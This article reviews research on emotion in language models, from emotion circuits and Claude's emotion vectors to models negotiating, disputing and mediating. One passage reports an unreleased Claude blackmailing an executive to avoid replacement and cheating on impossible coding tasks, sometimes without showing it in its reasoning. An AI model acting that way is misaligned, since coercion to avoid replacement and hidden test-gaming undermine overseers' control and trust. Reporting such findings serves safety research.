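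Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, tried to find the components that produce emotional language. They asked Llama 3.2 3B to respond to 480 everyday events in each of six emotions. For each event, they subtracted the average activations across the six replies from the activations for each reply, which left what was specific to each emotion. They then ranked neurons and attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer, by how strongly they pushed the model's activations toward a given emotion. Disabling the top two to four neurons in each layer sharply weakened the emotion signal, while disabling random ones had little effect.

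The researchers combined the top components from all the layers into an "emotion circuit" for each emotion. Stimulating these circuits produced the intended emotion in 99.65% of replies to new events, without any instruction to be emotional. Ordinary steering succeeded 91.22% of the time and prompting 98.96%, so the circuits beat prompting by about 20 replies in 2,880. GPT-4o-mini judged the replies, with manual checks.

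Wang and colleagues criticise the ICT paper on two grounds. They say that its effects are unstable across layers, which they take to suggest that emotion depends on processes spread through the model. This is the weaker criticism, because one would also expect localised processing to produce effects only in certain layers. Their own circuits span the whole model partly because their method gives every layer a minimum number of components. They also say that the paper studies how models recognise emotion and not how they express it, which is fair, but the ICT group set out to study recognition.

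Some independent evidence supports wider processing. In *Do Large Language Models Have “Emotion Neurons”?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) disabled emotion-related neurons in different ranges of layers and concluded that models process emotion across many layers. The two views are compatible if attention gathers the decisive information in the middle layers while other layers contribute to it or convert it into words.

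Steering that works on one model may also fail on another. When Wang and colleagues applied ordinary steering to Qwen 2.5 7B, it worked more than 92% of the time for happiness and surprise but less than 5% of the time for anger, sadness, fear and disgust. They suspect that safety training makes negative emotions harder to induce, but they did not test this.

### Emotion concepts in Claude

Anthropic found 171 emotion representations in a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers had the model write short stories about characters experiencing each emotion, then recorded its activations as it processed those stories. They derived a direction, or "emotion vector", for each emotion from these activations.

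One of their checks addresses the worry that models only associate words. In the prompt, a user says they have taken a dose of the painkiller Tylenol and asks for advice, and the researchers changed only the size of the dose. As the dose became life-threatening, the "afraid" vector grew more active and the "calm" vector less active. Word association could not easily produce this, because the words stayed the same.

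The vectors also affected what Claude did. In one test, Claude played an email assistant that learned it was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. An early, unreleased version of the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. Steering towards desperation made blackmail more common, and steering towards calm made it less common. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* gives the resulting rates as 72% and 0%, but describes changing both vectors together, whereas Anthropic reports steering with each separately. Steering towards desperation also made Claude cheat more on impossible programming tasks, sometimes with no sign of emotion in its written reasoning.

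The "desperate" vector was also active when Claude read the executive's pleas to a colleague to keep the affair quiet. The model therefore uses at least some of the same internal representations to represent another person's emotion and to shape its own behaviour. The ICT experiments could not have shown this because they examined only the labels that models produced.

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Amit Goldenberg and James Gross accept that Claude evaluates situations in a way somewhat like appraisal, but they object that the vectors are too uniform. People's reactions to the same event vary, and brain-imaging research has not found a consistent pattern of activity for each human emotion. A fixed "afraid" vector therefore seems to them more like knowledge of what fear means than like fear. This objection doesn't undermine the ICT paper, because a stable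 concept of fear is useful for working out what someone else feels. The paper's steering experiment also reproduces, on a very small scale, the variation they emphasise. When the appraisal of the same story changes, so does the emotion.

Goldenberg and Gross also object that the vectors do not shift Claude's attention or decision speed. They base this partly on the fixed structure of each pass through the network. That structure does prevent the model from finishing a single pass early, but the weight attention gives to each word varies with the text, and a model can write more or less reasoning before it acts. Researchers could measure whether steering towards fear changes either of these for a sustained period, which is the kind of evidence Goldenberg and Gross ask for.

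## Models as negotiators, disputants and mediators

A model that misreads the other side's mood or priorities in a negotiation can lose the deal. Gratch's group and its collaborators have tested how well language models interpret negotiations, take part in disputes and, most recently, mediate them.

### Understanding a negotiation

In *Are LLMs Effective Negotiators?*, Kwon, Weiss and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 and five other models on 35 tasks, using transcripts of four similar negotiation exercises. In one exercise, two neighbours at a campsite chat until they agree how to divide spare food, water and firewood. Each has private priorities and scores 5 points for every package of the item they need most, 4 for the next and 3 for the last. Before the conversation starts, a model has to state its own priorities. During the conversation, it infers the other side's priorities and writes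 the next message. At the end, it works out the final deal and how satisfied the players were.

GPT-4 did best overall, but it correctly answered only 81% of the questions about the set-up, even though the answers were in the prompt. It correctly answered 65% of the questions about the final deal. When the researchers retried some of the arithmetic tasks and asked it to reason step by step, its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. As a conversation went on, the models became better at inferring the other side's priorities but worse at remembering their own.

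Five expert judges, including some of the researchers, rated sample replies from 1 to 5. In the campsite exercise, GPT-4's replies scored 4.05 for coherence and 3.24 for strategy, against 4.14 and 3.38 for people's, and neither difference was significant. In a simpler exercise about dividing balls, hats and books, GPT-4 was again as coherent as people but clearly less strategic (4.04 against 4.39). The judges rated single replies, so the scores don't show how well GPT-4 would do over a whole negotiation. The models also tended to agree to unfair offers, and rewording the prompt did not easily fix this. When one camper said they had a fire starter and could give up all the wood, the models didn't use this information in their counter-offers.

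GPT-4 was much worse at judging how people felt about the result. Its ratings of players' satisfaction correlated with the players' own ratings at only about 0.3, and it sometimes labelled satisfied players as dissatisfied. When a player strongly liked their partner, GPT-4 predicted a neutral or slightly favourable opinion more than half the time. Kwon and colleagues did not ask people to guess satisfaction from the same transcripts, so GPT-4 may have done poorly partly because the transcripts reveal too little about how players felt. This was a problem with short descriptions of emotional events, where human readers also missed much of what the writers felt.

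### Reading anger in a dispute

A car buyer who dislikes one dealer's price can go to another dealer, but a customer who has already paid for the wrong item has to resolve the problem with that seller. Conflict researchers call the first situation deal-making and the second a dispute. Anger often wins concessions in deal-making but tends to provoke retaliation in a dispute.

In *KODIS*, Hale, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) studied disputes on a large scale by having online workers argue over a basketball jersey in a text chat. The buyer is told that they ordered a Kobe Bryant jersey for a sick nephew and received something else, while the seller is told that the listing never promised a particular player. In the scenario, each has also posted a damaging review of the other. They can settle the refund, the two reviews and any apologies, or walk away once they have exchanged eight messages.

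Beforehand, participants divided 100 points among these issues by how much each mattered to them. They could earn a bonus of up to $3, depending on how well they did by those priorities. Even so, about 18% of the disputes ended in an impasse, compared with 3.5% of campsite negotiations. The collection, KODIS, has 4,061 participants from more than 75 countries, some of whom argued with GPT-4 because no human partner was available.

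Rakshit, Hale and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution*, tested whether GPT-4o could recognise emotion in disputes between people. For each message, GPT-4o divided a total weight of 1 among six emotions and "neutral". They compared it with T5, an older Google model that other researchers had trained to label emotions in tweets. T5 labelled the message "I have proof, and you're not willing to look at it" as joy, while GPT-4o labelled it as anger. Over whole disputes, GPT-4o's anger scores correlated at 0.54 with how much frustration participants said each side had expressed, against 0.29 for T5's. Frustration is not quite the same as anger, and expressed frustration is easier to detect in text than unexpressed frustration.

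The researchers then used the emotion scores to predict how participants felt about the deal, the fairness of the process, their relationship with the other side, and themselves (for example, whether they had lost face). On average, GPT-4o's scores explained 27% of the variation in these feelings and T5's explained 11%. GPT-4o was given the earlier messages and a "neutral" label, which T5 was not, but without either it still explained 25%. For buyers' feelings about the process and the relationship, the figure was nearly half. In earlier research on deal-making, anger recognised by software had explained only about 5% of the variation in satisfaction.

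These figures come from a sample of 406 disputes. Prediction was weaker across cultures. Hale and colleagues fitted a model to half of the disputes between Americans, and it explained 24% of the variation in the other half, 14% in disputes between Mexicans and only 5% in disputes between South Africans. GPT-4o may have misread some of the South Africans' messages, or anger may have had different consequences for them.

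The emotion scores also show how disputes that ended in an impasse differed from those that ended in agreement. Buyers usually began angrier than sellers. In disputes that reached an impasse, the seller replied with anger and the buyer grew angrier. In those that ended in agreement, the seller stayed calmer and expressed more compassion at the start, and the buyer's anger faded. This fits the idea that anger escalates disputes, but the sellers who stayed calm may have faced more reasonable buyers.

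### Playing a disputant

A model that could argue as people do would let researchers test ideas on simulated disputants before real ones. In *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) had each of four models play both sides of the jersey dispute 250 times and compared the results with 248 disputes between people. They gave the simulated buyers and sellers a range of personalities and priorities similar to the human participants'.

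To compare how anger developed, a separate classifier scored each message for anger. A method called dynamic time warping then stretched or compressed pairs of conversations so that their rises and falls lined up, and measured the difference that remained. Anger scores of 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 and of 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 would count as identical, because the second conversation has the same flare-up one message later. Human disputes also differ from one another, by 0.86 on average. The researchers therefore subtracted this figure from the average distance between a GPT-4.1 dispute and a human one:

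anger-trajectory gap = |1.05 − 0.86| = 0.19

GPT-4.1's unrounded gap is 0.195, the smallest of the four models. The paper's discussion mistakenly gives it as 1.05. A gap of 0 would mean that GPT-4.1's disputes were, on average, no further from human disputes than human disputes are from each other. They could still differ from human disputes, because two faults can cancel out. If a model's disputes were all alike and slightly too angry, their sameness would lower the average distance and the extra anger would raise it.

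The researchers also compared bargaining strategies by sorting statements into types. These included appeals to someone's needs, appeals to rules or fairness, threats, proposals and plain facts. In the table, anger runs from 0 to 1, and a smaller gap means closer to people:

| Disputants | Anger-trajectory gap | Average anger | Strategy gap | Disputes ending in a walk-away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
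| People | – | 0.29 | – | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.195 | 0.47 | 0.103 | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.465 | 0.47 | 0.125 | 18% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.345 | 0.50 | 0.102 | 53% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.363 | 0.65 | 0.018 | 0% |

No model matched people most closely on every measure. Claude used nearly the same mix of strategies as people, but it expressed the most anger and almost never walked away. All four models expressed more anger than people did, and their anger varied less from one dispute to the next.

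The anger levels may be unreliable, because the classifier seems to have reacted to wording as much as to hostility. In one Claude dispute, the buyer thanked the seller for offering to remove a review and politely asked again for an apology. The classifier scored this message 0.87, but scored the seller's earlier refusal to apologise only 0.15.

A follow-up, *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), examined whether assigned personalities affect models' behaviour as real ones affect people's. The prompt described each simulated disputant with 15 adjectives, three for each of the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness. None of the traits predicted how many points a human participant won, but more agreeable disputants simulated by GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash won fewer points. Neurotic people were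 less likely to accept an offer, but no model showed this effect.

Part of the agreeableness effect may come from the set-up. The researchers made apologies matter more to agreeable simulated disputants, following a pattern in the human data, which changed how the same deal would score. The models were also explicitly told to act in character, while the human participants had only filled in a personality questionnaire. Stronger effects in the models are therefore unsurprising, but they would mislead anyone who used such simulations to predict how agreeable people fare in disputes.

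The models also differed from people in how their arguments developed. People mostly began by establishing the facts, then moved on to needs, proposals and concessions. The models tended to make proposals from the start and concede earlier, though Claude was again the closest to the human pattern. GPT-4o mini was quicker than people to escalate, while Claude nearly always calmed things down.

### Giving a virtual human a personality

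ICT's older virtual humans needed hand-written rules to match their gestures to their words. In *Can LLMs Generate Behaviors for Embodied Virtual Agents Based on Personality Traits?*, Han, Kwon and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write each reply for an animated man, either extroverted or introverted, and pick matching actions from a list, such as a broad smile, a narrow gesture or faster speech. The character appeared in a version of the jersey dispute and in a friendly getting-to-know-you conversation.

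Thirty people each watched a video of both characters in one of the two situations, and they rated the extroverted character as clearly more extroverted. Most said that his words had influenced them more than his body language. The personalities came across less clearly in the dispute, where viewers said in 67% of their answers that the body language fully fitted the character's personality, compared with 93% in the friendly conversation. A text classifier labelled 97.5% of the extrovert's messages and 50% of the introvert's as extroverted in the friendly conversation, but 68% of each in the dispute. Han and colleagues suggest that pursuing a goal leaves less room to show personality.

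The result is partly due to the designers, who built the list of actions from research on how extroverts and introverts behave and chose a different voice for each character after a trial with 15 people. The viewers watched recordings, so the study doesn't show whether people would perceive the same personalities in a live conversation.

### Mediating a dispute

A mediator has to judge when to step in as well as what to say. *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, by Hale, Kim and colleagues, tests GPT-4 on both. In the first study, GPT-4 read 1,782 KODIS disputes between people, one exchange at a time, and rated the need to intervene from 1 to 10. Its ratings averaged 5.5 in disputes that ended in an impasse and 3.2 in those that ended in agreement, although it had not seen the endings. In the second study, 106 people compared an intervention by GPT-4 with one by an untrained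 person in the same dispute, without being told which was which. Seventy-one preferred GPT-4's and 35 preferred the person's.

*Robots in the Middle* (Tan, Westermann and colleagues, 2024), a study from outside the group, reported a similar result. In a blind evaluation on 50 written disputes, models did better than human annotators at choosing and writing interventions. The disputants in both comparisons never saw these interventions, so nobody knows whether the messages would have helped.

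The second study by Hale and colleagues put untrained human mediators into 98 live disputes and compared their interventions with those GPT-4o would have made. In the half of disputes where the mediator's timing was closer to the model's, 11% ended in an impasse, compared with 29% in the other half. The link between similar timing and fewer impasses was clearer for mediators who intervened for the same reasons as the model.

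The researchers take this as a sign that the model can mediate, but easy disputes could produce the same pattern. A conversation that stays friendly needs little intervention from either the mediator or the model, so their timing matches, and the dispute also ends well.

Hale and Gratch later put an AI mediator into live disputes. The 164 participants all played the seller, and GPT-4o always played the buyer. Fifty-five participants had an AI mediator, 50 had another online worker as mediator, and 59 had none. In the AI-mediated disputes, GPT-5 mini rated the need to intervene after each message. When the rating was above seven, the larger GPT-5 wrote a message to both sides. The human mediators had nearly the same instructions, and both kinds of mediator could see how much each issue mattered to the two sides.

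GPT-4.1 scored the emotion in the sellers' messages from 0 to 1. Average negative emotion (anger, fear and sadness combined) fell from 0.24 just before an AI mediator's message to 0.18 just after it, about a third of a standard deviation. It did not fall significantly after a human mediator's message.

Mediators may step in when tempers are at their worst, so the drop in negative emotion after the AI's messages might have happened anyway. To check, the researchers had GPT-5 mini mark where it would have intervened in the disputes without a mediator. Negative emotion did not fall significantly at those points, which makes it more likely that the AI's messages caused the drop.

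The AI mediator made much less difference to whether people settled. With it, 47% of disputes ended in an impasse, compared with 58% with a human mediator and 54% with no mediator. Differences of this size could easily arise by chance, and reliably detecting a real difference of 11 percentage points would take more than 300 disputes in each group.

The researchers also tested whether the AI helped people find deals that were good for both sides. This is possible only when the two sides care about different things, which they measured as integrative potential:

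integrative potential = 1 − (b · s) ÷ (|b| |s|)

Here b and s list the points that the buyer and the seller gave each issue. The measure is 0 if they divided their points in the same proportions. It is 1 if, say, the buyer cared only about the refund and the seller only about the buyer's review, because each could have everything they wanted.

As this potential increased, the AI mediator seemed to raise the two sides' combined points more relative to a human mediator, but the result narrowly missed significance (p = .056, against the usual threshold of .05). The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests because the result depends heavily on sellers with unusual priorities. The buyer's priorities never changed, and a seller with average priorities would have had an integrative potential of less than 0.1. A walk-away also counted as zero points, so higher totals could reflect more agreements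 as well as better ones.

Any advantage the AI had may have come from suggesting trade-offs more often in its messages. It did so at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators. For example, it would propose that the buyer return the jersey for a full refund but pay the postage, while a typical human mediator told both sides that they would have to compromise.

The emotion result relies on GPT-4.1's scores, which had almost no relation to human ratings for two of the three parts of "negative emotion". When Hale and Gratch compared the scores with people's ratings of 50 messages, the correlation was 0.58 for anger but only 0.10 for sadness and 0.03 for fear. Anger and fear contributed most to the AI mediator's advantage, but neither was significant on its own. The scores also describe what sellers wrote, and someone choosing between two concrete offers may write more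 calmly while feeling just as angry.

It is also unclear whether the results would hold with a human buyer. The researchers used GPT-4o partly to make sure there was something to mediate, since many human buyers in KODIS never became angry. But over half of the disputes with GPT-4o ended in an impasse, about three times the rate in KODIS. In the simulated disputes, models playing the buyer and seller also conceded earlier than people and stuck more rigidly to one way of arguing, so a human buyer might be less willing than GPT-4o to accept a proposal written by GPT-5.

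The human mediators were online workers with a page of instructions, and the sellers they helped did no better than those with no mediator. Professional mediators would be a harder test, and they might not try to reduce the anger people express. Hale and Gratch cite a survey in which most professional mediators said they encourage people to express their emotions freely.
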